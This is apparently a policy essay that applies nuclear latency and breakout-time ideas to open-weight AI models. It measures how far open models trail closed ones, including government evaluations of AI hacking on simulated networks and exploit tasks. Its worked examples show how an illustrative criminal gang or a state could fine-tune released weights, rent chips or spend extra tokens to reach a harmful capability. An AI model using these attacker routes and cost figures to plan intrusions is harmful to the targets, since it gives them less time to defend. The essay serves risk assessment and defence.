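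The calculation omits some things that would slow a breakout. It generally assumes that the centrifuges run at full capacity without accidents and that the government doesn't hesitate. It also doesn't account for whether the government wants a bomb. In 1958, the CIA judged that France, Canada and Sweden were the only non-nuclear countries that could build one within five years, and of the three, only France ever did.

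### Knowledge, skill and machinery

Countries take much longer to reach the point where they can break out. Those that built enrichment or reprocessing plants took about six years on average to show that the technology worked and ten to produce significant amounts of material. In a 2005 study cited by Fuhrmann, Zentner and colleagues found that only seven of the eighteen countries that had tried to develop centrifuges succeeded. Those seven took an average of ten years to open a first demonstration plant and fifteen to open a large one. Iran took twenty-one. Researchers disagree about why the process is so slow, and therefore about how outsiders can prolong it.

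A shortage of published science does not seem to be the main reason. In 1964, the American weapons laboratory at Livermore began the Nth Country Experiment to find out whether a country could design a bomb without access to secrets. Three physicists with new doctorates and no weapons experience worked on it, with no more than two at a time for most of the project. They could use only unclassified sources. When they wanted to run a test, they described it, and the laboratory's experts told them what the result would have been. After about two and a half years, the laboratory judged that they had produced a credible design.

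So even in the 1960s, secrecy about the design offered limited protection. But the physicists never had to obtain fissile material or build anything, and they had free access to people who knew how a test would turn out. A real new programme would have to run the tests itself or do without them.

For a 1995 article, the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi interviewed designers at the American nuclear weapons laboratories. They argued that much of what designers know is tacit, meaning that people learn it by working alongside someone experienced and can't fully write it down. For example, designers have to judge how far to trust a computer prediction about an untested design. The Soviet Union had detailed information from spies about the first American bomb but didn't test a copy until 1949. MacKenzie and Spinardi suggested that if designers stopped testing and then retired without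 training successors, the skill might die out, and nuclear weapons could in a sense be uninvented, although people could invent them again.

Fuhrmann considers nuclear knowledge much more durable, since bombs can destroy a plant but not the expertise of the hundreds or thousands of people who built it. A country that developed its own technology can rebuild its sites within a few years. The two views are compatible if they concern different time scales, because an experienced workforce can recover from an air raid but may lose its skills after thirty years without practice. A country that bought its equipment abroad is in a weaker position. Libya got centrifuges from the network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan and gave up its programme in 2003 without having produced a significant amount of enriched uranium.

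Bad management also slows countries down. The political scientist Jacques Hymans calculated that successful nuclear programmes begun before 1970 took about seven years on average, while those begun later took about seventeen, even though the science had become more widely known. Most of the later programmes failed. In *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (2012), he blamed this on rulers who treated scientists as personal servants. These rulers set impossible deadlines, promoted loyal people over competent ones and punished those who reported problems, as Saddam Hussein's government did in Iraq. Programmes did much better where scientists could run their own work as professionals, as in China.

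Hymans's *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation* (2013) addresses the widespread fear that Iranian and North Korean recklessness could set off a runaway spread of nuclear weapons. His account of mismanagement suggests that forecasts based on technology alone will tend to be too alarming, and that outside pressure can backfire, since an attack may persuade a dictator to leave the scientists alone and give them what they need. But the argument depends on fairly few programmes, and the later ones also faced stricter export controls and more determined opposition, so it is hard to say how much of the extra ten years was due to bad management.

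R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear scientist at MIT, argued in 2014 that export controls deserve less credit than they usually get. Kemp reviewed the history of centrifuge programmes in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* and found that small teams with modest resources had often built working machines without much foreign help. The early designs were simple by later standards, and ordinary manufacturing had improved enough since then that most countries could probably make them. Export controls could still delay a country that wanted to buy centrifuges, but they would not stop one willing to build its own. Centrifuge plants are also fairly easy to hide.

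Kemp's conclusion seems to conflict with the finding that only seven of eighteen countries succeeded. Part of the difference may come from how success is defined, because building a few working centrifuges is much easier than running thousands of them together for years. Some of the other eleven countries may also have stopped because their governments no longer wanted a bomb enough to finish a difficult project, not because their engineers failed.

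If Kemp is right, slowing a programme down is useful mainly because it gives time to change what the government wants. Narang recommends both delaying the programme and strengthening the politicians who oppose a bomb. Shaw reports that Narang considers the 2015 Iran deal a model of this, because it lengthened the breakout time and deepened the divisions in Tehran over whether to build a weapon. Narang adds that the biggest threat to its success was domestic politics in the United States, which abandoned the deal less than three years after it took effect.

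## How far the nuclear ideas apply to downloadable models

Publishing a model's weights is a little like giving away partly enriched uranium. Someone else has done most of the expensive work, and what the recipient can make with the result depends on their equipment and skill. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) similarly compares data centres to enrichment plants. Both cost a lot to build, have peaceful and harmful uses, and can be measured, in operations per watt for computing and in level of enrichment for uranium.

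Unlike a kilogram of uranium, which only one country can own, the same model weights can be held by a million people at once. This difference makes the idea of latency only slightly less applicable to downloadable models, but it affects breakout time more and hedging most.

### Latency depends on who has the weights

Applying the idea of latency to a model means judging its release by what people could get the model to do, as well as by its test scores at release. OpenAI did this when it fine-tuned gpt-oss to be as dangerous as possible.

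In the nuclear research, counts of enrichment and reprocessing plants were more useful than general indexes because they showed who had already done the hardest part. A single danger score for a model would probably mislead as those indexes did. It is more useful to identify the hardest part of a particular harm and check whether the release does it for people. For hacking, that may be training a strong base model, which a release makes available to everyone. For a biological weapon, it is more likely to be laboratory work, which people would still have to do themselves.

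Nuclear latency is also a property of a country, which has the plants, the engineers and the government that might use them. A model's weights do nothing until someone runs them, so its latent capability depends on who downloads it.

The time needed to improve a downloadable model can change even though the file stays the same. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that agree to stop improving their AI systems while their computing power keeps doubling every six months. The weaker country is six months behind. If it secretly resumed work at the start of the pause, it would take 12 months to catch up. If it waited a year, it would take 8.6 months, and if it waited two years, 5.7 months, although the gap between the models would be the same. With as much computing power as the stronger country, it could close that gap in 4.4 months even if it resumed at the start of the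 pause. Gan chose the inputs for illustration, so the figures aren't forecasts, but they show why the visible gap is a poor guide to how much time there is to respond.

The work needed to make a released model dangerous can also shrink as chips, training methods and tools improve. It might take six months at release but only one month two years later. Any estimate of latent capability therefore needs to state the date it applies to.

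### A breakout time for released weights

Some writers on AI have borrowed the term "breakout time". *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) includes among its open research questions how countries could lengthen breakout time by dismantling data centres or deleting their strongest models. It warns that breakout times may be very short, even with limited computing power, if a country still has AI that can do AI research. *AI Breakout Time*, a forum post from September 2026, uses the 2015 Iran deal as a model for an international pause in AI development. Both are about governments and large developers that have agreed to limit AI development. People who download a model have made no such agreement, so breakout time needs a different definition for released models.

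For a named actor and a named harm, the breakout time of a released model is the shortest time in which the actor could get from the published weights to the harm:

B = min (C + D + F + S + P)

C is the time needed to obtain computing power, D to collect training data, F to do the further training and S to build or find the tools the model will use. P is the time needed for the steps that no model supplies, such as buying materials or collecting a ransom. The minimum is over the different routes open to the actor, who might train the model, pay somebody else to do it or wait for a suitable version to appear online. (If the actor can do some of the work in parallel, the total is shorter than the sum.)

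Nuclear breakout time ends when the material for a bomb is ready, whereas this measure runs until the harm occurs. Breakout time also starts when a government decides to build a bomb, which outsiders may be able to detect. For a publicly released model, it is safer to count from the day of publication, because someone may start work immediately.

In the hospital example, the open-weight model of month 3 had 54 points when the gang needed 60. A lone novice also wants to break into the hospital but lacks the gang's tools. A state wants to black out a rival's power grid for several weeks, which takes 85 points and therefore a very large training run. All the figures are invented.

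| Weeks needed for | Lone novice | Criminal group | State |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Computing power (C) | 1 | 1 | 17 |
| Data (D) | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Further training (F) | 30 | 3 | 8 |
| Tools (S) | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| Steps no model supplies (P) | 9 | 8 | 12 |
| Breakout time (B) | 50 | 14 | 44 |

The novice spends most of the time on training the model further, mainly on learning how to do it. The criminal group is slowed by parts of the crime that have little to do with the model, such as studying the target and arranging to collect the money.

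The state's biggest delay is getting computing power, because it has to build a data centre. Doing so in seventeen weeks would be fast but possible. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) cites Epoch AI's finding that the fastest-built frontier data centre so far took around four months, while the fastest planned gigawatt-scale site will take twelve months. If the state needed the larger site, its breakout time would rise to 79 weeks. If it already had a suitable data centre and needed only a week to free it up, its breakout time would fall to 28 weeks. Controls on chips could therefore delay the state by many months, but they would barely affect a gang that can rent what it needs in a week.

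The gang has a 60-point model after six weeks. If anyone then posts a copy online, the novice can skip the data and the training, which cuts the novice's breakout time from 50 weeks to 22, including the six-week wait. Nuclear programmes have no close equivalent. A. Q. Khan's network sold Libya centrifuges, but Libya still had to get them working, and the network could not have supplied every other country at the same time.

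The measure also shows how a model below the threshold can do harm. Fourteen weeks after the release, a little after month 6, the gang would be ready to break in. Without this release, it would have to wait for the 60-point model of month 5 and then spend nine weeks on computing power and its own preparations. The weaker model therefore brings the break-in forward by nearly four weeks.

### How a developer could use the figure

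*AI Breakout Time* proposes limiting model capability during a pause according to how long a skilled, well-funded team would need to get from the permitted models to gravely dangerous ones. It recommends a breakout time of two to three years because the estimate could easily be wrong. If the estimate were three times too long, a three-year target would still leave one year, while a one-year target would leave only four months. If each developer had fewer chips, the agreement could permit a more capable model for the same breakout time.

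Similarly, a release rule could let a developer publish a model only if the shortest breakout time was longer than the time defenders needed, plus an allowance for error. The hospital takes four months, or about 17 weeks, to repair its weaknesses. If it starts on the day of publication, the gang's breakout time of 14 weeks is too short, and the developer should wait or help the hospital start earlier.

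Nobody can calculate F the way a physicist calculates enrichment. A centrifuge does a known amount of work in a month, and the IAEA's significant quantity gives everyone the same target. No standard amount of training turns a 54-point model into a 60-point one, and the score the gang needs is also uncertain. If it needs only 50 points, the model is already good enough and the breakout time is nine weeks. If it needs 70, three weeks of training may not be enough, and perhaps no amount of training the gang can afford would be. A developer that reported "14 weeks" without this range would be claiming far more certainty than it had.

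*AI Breakout Time* suggests that AI also differs from uranium enrichment because AI progress speeds itself up, while half a stock of enriched uranium doesn't help anyone make the other half. This is true, but the two are more alike than the post implies. In both cases, the last stretch is much quicker than the remaining distance suggests, though for different reasons. Most of the work of enrichment comes early, while better AI models help engineers build their successors.

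### Hedging by developers and governments

The idea of hedging helps to explain behaviour only if someone has an intention and others can form some view of it.

Developers fit this description to some extent. One that has trained a model but not yet published it can still choose whether to do so, and rivals, customers and governments will want to know what it plans. But holding an unpublished model isn't enough to make a company a hedger. When Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3 on July 17, 2026, it planned to release the full weights by July 27, according to Scientific American, so outsiders had no need to guess. Z.ai's two-week delay with GLM-5.3 was too short for anyone to learn much from it. DeepSeek's policy, under which it may publish its strongest models if they pass certain tests, is closer to hedging because the company could still either publish or withhold them.

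A developer could in principle use such an option as leverage, for example by warning a government that it will publish its best model if it loses access to chips. Latent nuclear states have used similar leverage to influence others, and the ones that showed restraint did better. But a state can keep its enrichment plants and go on offering restraint for decades, whereas a developer's unpublished model is useful as a threat for only a few months, until rivals publish something as good. The developer also loses this leverage once it publishes the model.

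The nuclear ideas fit governments better, and China is the obvious example. The Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* attributes China's support for open weights partly to a shortage of computing power. Open weights also give Chinese chipmakers models to design for, and let the government and army run models offline on classified data without depending on a foreign company. But Chinese officials are also considering limits on foreign access to the most advanced models. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* describes closed-door talks about this since June 2026, with options ranging from light registration to keeping the best models inside China.

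Outsiders can see some of these signals but often misread them. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, recalls that Xi Jinping told a conference in July that countries must "encourage open source and openness". Some observers took this as a decision to keep publishing whatever the risks, but Xi's next point was about ensuring "security and controllability". Webster thinks China's leaders want both and have not yet decided how to balance them.

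That may be hedging or ordinary indecision. Levite's definition requires a deliberate strategy, and a government whose ministries are still arguing may not have one. If China is hedging, and supports open weights mainly because it is short of computing power, it might support them less as its own chips improve, much as Narang expects a country to stop hedging when its situation changes. If officials simply haven't made up their minds, a single serious incident could settle the question.

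The nuclear idea hardly fits people who download models. A country can gain something from seeming close to a bomb, but a would-be attacker usually gains nothing from seeming close to an attack. A ransomware gang does need a fearsome reputation, but it starts bargaining after the break-in. Nobody can offer an anonymous user reassurance in return for restraint, or tell from a download whether the user is a student or a criminal.

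Even the company that runs a closed model may know very little about its users. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) gives the example of the June export controls on Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, when Anthropic disabled both models for everyone because it could not verify each user's nationality in real time. A developer that releases its weights is even less able to judge the intentions of the strangers who copy them.

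### No enriched uranium

Many objections to the nuclear comparison start with the material a bomb needs. Narayanan and Kapoor, in their follow-up for the Knight First Amendment Institute, write that nuclear controls took decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation, but were at least partly enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium. They see no such physical bottleneck in AI. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) adds that models spread cheaply once their weights are out. Sherman (2026), in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control*, argues that export controls have worked far worse on software and data, which people can copy, than on physical goods.

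Chips are the best candidate for a scarce material. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) sets out the case that frontier training needs enormous computing power and that outsiders can detect it. Their supply chain is also narrower than the one for centrifuges. According to *AI Breakout Time*, one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips. It sells about 60 a year at $200 million to $400 million each.

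But this scarcity matters most for training the next leading model. Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, separates policies aimed at the frontier from those aimed at a fixed level of capability, such as the ability to help a novice attack a power grid. Frontier policies can rely on the size and expense of the biggest data centres, but the second kind gets harder every year as training gets cheaper. Toner asks readers to imagine that a nuclear weapon needed less and less uranium, until the traces in ordinary soil were enough and inspectors had to watch anyone with a large plot of land.

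The thought experiment describes the gang's position well but the state's poorly. In the table, computing power takes up 17 of the state's 44 weeks but only one of the gang's 14. Publishing weights sharpens the contrast, because the developer has already done the part of the work that needs the most chips. Hatz (2025) reports in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* that Sastry and colleagues acknowledge this limit to their comparison, noting that releasing trained weights has no direct nuclear parallel and could undermine controls on hardware.

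Publishing a model's weights also limits what any later agreement can achieve. *AI Breakout Time* proposes that governments order companies to destroy the weights of their most dangerous closed models, which would force everyone to start from a less capable model. But anyone could still start from the best open-weight model already published.

### What inspectors could see

Nuclear inspectors can visit a plant and weigh the material in it, and some nuclear events can be detected from far away. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* describes how British and American weather aircraft, fitted with paper filters, collected radioactive traces of the first Soviet bomb test. Some senior American officials still did not believe the test had happened. According to the essay, no equivalent signal is likely when a country's AI crosses a critical threshold.

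Nuclear-style verification could plausibly work for large training runs. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (Baker, 2023) studied nuclear treaties for lessons about AI and, in Hatz's account, concluded that verification could be manageable if inspectors concentrated on chips and developed their methods in advance. War on the Rocks points out that data centres and their power supplies are visible, and that an agreement could compel owners to hand over usage logs. It also recalls the test-ban negotiations of 1963, in which both governments proposed numbers that reflected how much doubt they would tolerate more than any technical finding. The resulting treaty left out underground tests, which were the ones that needed intrusive inspection.

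Further training of a released model, like an underground nuclear test, is hard to detect. A gang's three-week training run on rented chips looks much like a small company's run to make a model write better invoices. *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (2024) argues that small, hidden, augmented, decentralised and open-weight models all threaten forms of governance that depend on large, trackable clusters of chips. A gang working from published weights could be using all five kinds at once.

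The number of actors makes the problem worse. Nuclear scholars can study each of the 33 countries that have been able to make fissile material, but thousands of groups could work on a released model, and defenders have to worry about the luckiest or most skilled of them. Suppose a typical gang needs 14 weeks, but each has a 1% chance of finding a shortcut and finishing in four. If 300 gangs work independently, the chance that at least one finishes that soon is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. A typical breakout time is useful for assessing a state, but with so many groups defenders need to know the time in which the fastest few could finish, which is harder to estimate and can be much shorter.

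### Biology fits better than hacking

In biology, some of the physical obstacles apply again, because an attacker still has to do the laboratory work. Suppose a novice needs four weeks to get a released model working and 120 weeks for the laboratory work. A better model that eliminated the four weeks of setup would cut the breakout time by about 3%. One that explained failed experiments well enough to halve the laboratory work would cut it by almost half. For the hospital gang, having a 60-point model instead of a 54-point one saves five weeks out of 14, or 36%.

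The measure is therefore more useful in biology, where most of the time goes into steps that change slowly and that outsiders can study without knowing how fast the next training method will be. Some of these steps also go through DNA suppliers, who are much better placed to notice a dangerous request than the owner of a rented chip.

The resemblance to uranium is still limited. A country has to enrich every kilogram of uranium it uses, but microbes reproduce, so stopping most deliveries may not be enough. Laboratories have peaceful reasons to own nearly all the necessary equipment, and biology has no equivalent of the 25 kg threshold at which IAEA inspectors become concerned. A state with good laboratories may also face few of the delays that would stop a novice.

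A physical bottleneck in biology is a reason to screen DNA orders and track dangerous materials, which lengthens P for every attacker, whichever model they use. It does not make model weights easier to control. The case for withholding a model depends on how much, if at all, the model shortens P.

### How to tell whether the measure works

Hatz reviewed 43 works that apply nuclear history to AI governance, and defends them against the objection that the two technologies are too different. Hatz thinks the comparison can supply useful concepts, show which policies would fail and make ambitious proposals easier to discuss, even if AI is not much like a bomb. Breakout time has already helped identify policies that would fail, since it shows how little chip controls would delay a gang with published weights. But a borrowed concept can also bring false assumptions, such as that there is a single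 decision-maker or that an inspector will notice in time.

Toner's "adaptation buffer", which is much the same as preparation time, avoids some of these problems. Breakout time would extend this period at its end, because an attacker still has work to do after downloading a model. Toner also warns that someone might find a technique that suddenly makes already released models much better at hacking, which would reduce F for everyone at once.

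The extra concept is worth having only if people can estimate it consistently. A developer could test this by giving two independent teams the same weights, attacker description and harm, and asking each for a range of how long the attacker would need to cause that harm. If one team estimated three to five weeks and the other estimated one to two years, the measure would be no use for decisions, however carefully each team had worked.

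The estimates should also make testable predictions. Attackers' schedules aren't public, and serious attacks are too rare to provide much data, but parts of the sum are observable. On release day, a developer could record how long it expects outsiders to take to raise the model to a certain score, then check when a public version first reaches it. If the developer expected the first 60-point version after thirty weeks and it appeared after three, the developer would have good reason to distrust its other estimates for F.

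Finally, breakout time would have to lead to better decisions than simpler measures do. A developer already knows a model's test scores and roughly how far it trails the frontier, and could withhold any model that scores within, say, ten points of a threshold. Estimating five separate times is worth the extra work only if it improves on such a rule, for instance by showing that a 50-point model with freely available training data is more urgent than a 55-point one that needs months of specialised work. Researchers could test this on public models by ranking past releases both ways and checking which ranking better matches how soon people made them dangerous.

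## How far open-weight models trail closed ones

The lag between closed and open-weight models largely determines how much time defenders have to prepare. Estimates from 2026 range from two to ten months.

Researchers measure the lag by finding the earliest closed model that scored as well as an open-weight model on a test, then subtracting the closed model's release date from the open-weight model's. OpenAI released o1-preview, one of the first reasoning models, on September 12, 2024. DeepSeek released R1, which matched o1-preview on several tests, on January 20, 2025, so R1's lag on those tests was 130 days, or 4.3 months.

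### Deciding when a model has caught up

Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, it took the best open-weight model and found the last date when the best closed model was not significantly better. The lag between the two dates averaged four months.

That figure depends on a generous rule for when an open-weight model has caught up. Index scores are uncertain, so Epoch AI recalculated them many times from random resamples of the benchmark results. It counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it scored higher than the closed one in at least 5% of the resamples. When Epoch AI instead required the open-weight model's central estimate to be higher, the lag rose to six months.

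The gap in points fits the longer figure better. Open-weight models trailed by an average of 8 points, and Epoch AI found that the frontier had risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models. At that pace, the frontier takes nearly seven months to rise 8 points.

The rule can give different lags for the same model. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 when it came out in April 2026, slightly above OpenAI's GPT-5 from August 2025 (150.0) and slightly below Google's Gemini 3 Pro from November 2025 (153.5). Its lag is more than eight months measured from GPT-5's release and five months measured from Gemini 3 Pro's. The uncertainty in K2.6's score is wide enough to include both models' scores.

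A lag also grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model comes out. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag on a general index from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4 and 93 days behind on December 3. It was still the best open-weight model on the later date, with 337 points against 368 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI's average includes the wait for the next release, so it tends to be longer than a lag measured on release day.

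### Lags in hacking

For decisions about cyber risk, the lag in hacking skill is more useful than the lag on a general index. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the hacking lag at four to seven months in July 2026. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

The shorter end of the range comes from 70 narrow tasks, some that a data analyst could manage and others that require ten years' experience in security. At every level of difficulty, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which had come out four months earlier.

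The longer end of the range comes from simulated attacks on whole networks. One, "The Last Ones", has about 20 machines and 32 steps, and AISI thinks it would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled, which left it level with Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. AISI couldn't tell whether GLM-5.2 lacked the hacking skill for the next step or was bad at sustaining long tasks. AISI also has far fewer simulated networks than short tasks, so it treats this result as weaker evidence.

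Other estimates for hacking are similar. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gave that figure for GLM-5.3 in October. Lyptus Research found a lag of about 5.7 months, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months*. It rated each model by how long a person would need for the hardest hacking tasks the model could handle. For leading models, that time had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, so a model 5.7 months behind can handle tasks that take a person about half as long.

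Lyptus also found that a model's limit depended heavily on how much computing it could use. GPT-5.3-Codex's limit rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5 when it could use ten million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) instead of two million. Ordinary progress, at one doubling every 5.7 months, would take about ten months to produce the same increase. If open-weight models benefit as much from extra tokens, a gang that gave one five times as many tokens as a closed model could more than make up for the lag between them.

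### One model, four lags

DeepSeek published V4 Pro in April 2026. How far behind it was depended heavily on the test.

| Test of V4 Pro | Closed model with similar results | Lag |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Benchmarks that DeepSeek chose | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | About 2 months |
| AISI's narrow hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| AISI's simulated network | None (worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5) | More than 7 months |
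| CAISI's benchmarks in five fields | GPT-5 | About 8 months |

CAISI borrowed its method from school testing, where examiners estimate the ability of each pupil and the difficulty of each question together. The chance that a model with ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ is

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

CAISI then scored the models on a scale where each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by about ten. V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5, the best model in the comparison, scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds of success on any given task were about 14 times as high. On a task that GPT-5.5 solves half the time, V4 Pro would succeed about 7% of the time.

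Much of the difference between two months and eight probably comes from public benchmarks. Developers can train on tasks that closely resemble a public test, and the test's questions can end up in training data by accident. CAISI chose its benchmarks before seeing the results and included two that were not public.

*How far behind are open models*, a forum analysis of 17 benchmarks, found the same pattern on a larger scale. For each benchmark, it took a series of scores, usually every 5% mark, and measured how long after the first closed model an open-weight model passed each one. The roughly 110 measurements gave a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a result that fits this pattern, on a task few developers are likely to have trained for. Open-weight models were about seven months behind at working out from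 photos how to assemble IKEA furniture.

The private figure may be somewhat too high. Testers often run open-weight models through outside hosting companies to keep their questions away from the developer, and a badly configured copy can do worse than the original. But poor hosting can't be the whole explanation for the lag, because CAISI ran V4 Pro on its own servers, checked that it could reproduce one of DeepSeek's published scores, and still found a lag of eight months.

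Tests that have become too easy also hide the gap. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), GLM-5.2 scored 98% on a set of competition maths problems, and Claude Mythos Preview scored 95%. On a private test of rewriting programs in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and Mythos Preview 80%. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 similar to GPT-5.2, which was six months older, across all its tests, and similar to Opus 4.6, which was four months older, in hacking alone.

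The tests also overstate how far open-weight models trail closed ones for an attacker. AISI made no special effort to improve the open-weight models' performance, and thinks it slightly underestimated them as a result. CAISI tested the leading American models with their outer safeguards switched off. An attacker who can't get past those safeguards gets no benefit from the closed models' extra capability, and may already be better off with an open-weight model.

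Counting the time before release makes the lag longer. Researchers usually measure it from the closed model's public release, but the developer has had the model for longer. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) note in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that OpenAI released GPT-4 to the public 218 days after it finished training the model. They also estimate that if Anthropic finished training Mythos in mid-February, it waited 114 days before releasing Fable 5. Adding 114 days to a lag of four months gives nearly eight months. Defenders can use the extra time only if the developer warns them or gives them access to the model.

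### Kimi K3 on the simulated network

British and American evaluators jointly tested Kimi K3 in July 2026, before Moonshot released the model's weights. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average. GLM-5.2 had averaged step 11, and the best American models averaged step 28.5.

K3 completed all 32 steps in one of its ten attempts. The other nine must have averaged about 15 steps. The two most reliable closed models completed all 32 in six and seven attempts out of ten. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone directs it to and gives it a way in.

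Ten attempts are too few to estimate K3's success rate precisely. It succeeded once, which gives a 95% confidence interval from under 1% to about 45%. The simulation was also easier than most real networks, because it had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers had deliberately included a route through it.

K3 did worse at writing exploits, programs that take advantage of a software flaw. The evaluators gave it 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs programs on web pages. It often got part of the way, which earned it a score of 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. But it never reached the last stage, where an attacker can run any code on the target. The best closed models reached that stage for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

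K3 was only 95 days behind on Raschka's general index when its weights came out, but that figure would be a misleading summary of its hacking skill. On one hacking test it never achieved the most serious result, and on the other it occasionally did everything the best models can do.

### Whether the lag is shrinking

AISI's figures suggest that open-weight models are catching up in hacking, but the evidence on general ability is conflicting. Epoch AI found an average lag of three months in October 2025, slightly less than its figure for 2026. *How far behind are open models* found that the lag was smallest around the release of R1 in January 2025 and had grown since.

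Cloutier and colleagues argue that open-weight models catch up about twice as fast in each new era of AI. They count 8.5 months for the era that began with o1, because on their mix of tests the first version of R1 trailed by 12 points and only its May 2025 update closed the gap. In the current era of models that work as agents, Kimi K2.6 took 4.8 months to pass Opus 4.5, and GLM-5.2 took six months to pass GPT-5.2. These figures measure how long open-weight models take to match the models that opened an era, but not how far closed developers have advanced by then. Three eras are also a weak basis for forecasting that the catch-up time will keep halving.

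*A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026) shows how easily such trends mislead. In June, Dborin fitted a straight line to the lag on Artificial Analysis's main index and found that the lag would reach zero on December 3. He didn't take this very seriously, because the average lag over 18 benchmarks had stayed at just under five months throughout. When Raschka published his figures on December 3, using a related index, the best open-weight model was still 93 days behind.

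### Forecasts for Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026. Lag estimates published over the next few months could not include how long open-weight models would take to match it, because a lag can be measured only once the gap has closed. AISI warned in July that its own figures were not a prediction of whether open-weight models would make the same jump. Still, anyone planning for open-weight models to match Mythos Preview would probably have started with the usual lag.

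| Basis for the forecast | Lag | When a match was due |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Epoch AI's general index | 4 months, or 6 under the stricter rule | August or October 2026 |
| AISI's hacking tests | 4 to 7 months | August to November 2026 |
| CAISI's result for V4 Pro | 8 months | December 2026 |
| Private benchmarks in *How far behind are open models* | 8 to 10 months | December 2026 to February 2027 |
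| Lambert's range for reproducing a closed model | 6 to 18 months | October 2026 to October 2027 |

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14 and published the weights about two weeks later. Axios reports that, by Z.ai's own figures, GLM-5.3 beat Claude Fable 5 at finding known security flaws. A month later, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that models with capabilities similar to Mythos Preview's "have now arrived". They work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, but Lambert, who had been sceptical of the alarm over Mythos, also thought GLM-5.3 had reached that level.

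If that is right, the match took less than five months and the shortest forecasts were the most accurate. It is less clear that GLM-5.3 equalled Mythos Preview's overall hacking skill. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, wrote on October 23 that the best open-weight model scored about the same as the top closed models of six to seven months earlier. Six to seven months before October is about April, when Mythos Preview appeared, but the same interval before GLM-5.3's release in August is January or February, before Mythos Preview appeared.

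Forecasts that assume open-weight models trail closed ones by eight months or more seem to overestimate the lag in hacking. Most of them were based on tests of general skill, but Z.ai improved GLM-5.3's hacking considerably through post-training alone. A developer that focuses on one skill can close the gap in that skill much sooner than the average lag suggests.

### From rented chips to a desktop computer

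Some people who can download a model don't have the hardware to run it, so a capability reaches ordinary computers after a second delay. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched frontier performance within a year. If the same is true for hacking, by about April 2027 people could run a model at home that is as good at hacking as Mythos Preview. But Epoch AI measured general performance, and small models may be worse at long attacks than their benchmark scores suggest.

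Larger models are also becoming easier to run. Patience (2026) reports in *Patience on AI* that Meta's Muse Spark Open, an 816-billion-parameter model released in October 2026, runs on two high-end Apple desktop computers (Mac Studios).

Home computers are slow, however. At an assumed 20 tokens a second, a model could write a 2,000-token answer in less than two minutes but would need about 14 hours to write a million tokens. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens for each attempt on its simulated network, counting both what the model read and what it wrote. A gang would be better off renting chips for an attempt that long, and the price would hardly deter it. AISI estimated that a full-length attempt cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro at list prices, compared with $85 for Opus 4.5 or 4.6. Home hardware is more useful to someone who wants a few detailed answers, such as help with a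 failed experiment, and doesn't want a hosting company to have a record of the questions.

### Measuring danger instead of distance

These lags don't show whether an open-weight model has become dangerous. GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind in October, yet *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) found that it could build a working attack on the Firefox browser for about $1,000.

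The dispute over the lag itself would be fairly easy to narrow. Independent evaluators would need to give open and closed models the same private tasks, put equal effort into eliciting each model's best performance, and report results at several budgets. Developers of closed models would also have to disclose when their models first had each capability, since only they know.

To find out whether a model is dangerous, evaluators have to test it on the task itself. They need simulated networks with working defences and people watching for intruders, and trials that compare attackers of a stated skill level with and without the model. They also need many more attempts. Measuring a success rate of about 10% to within three percentage points takes nearly 400 attempts, which would cost less than $18,000 at $46 each.

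## How much capability further training draws out of released weights

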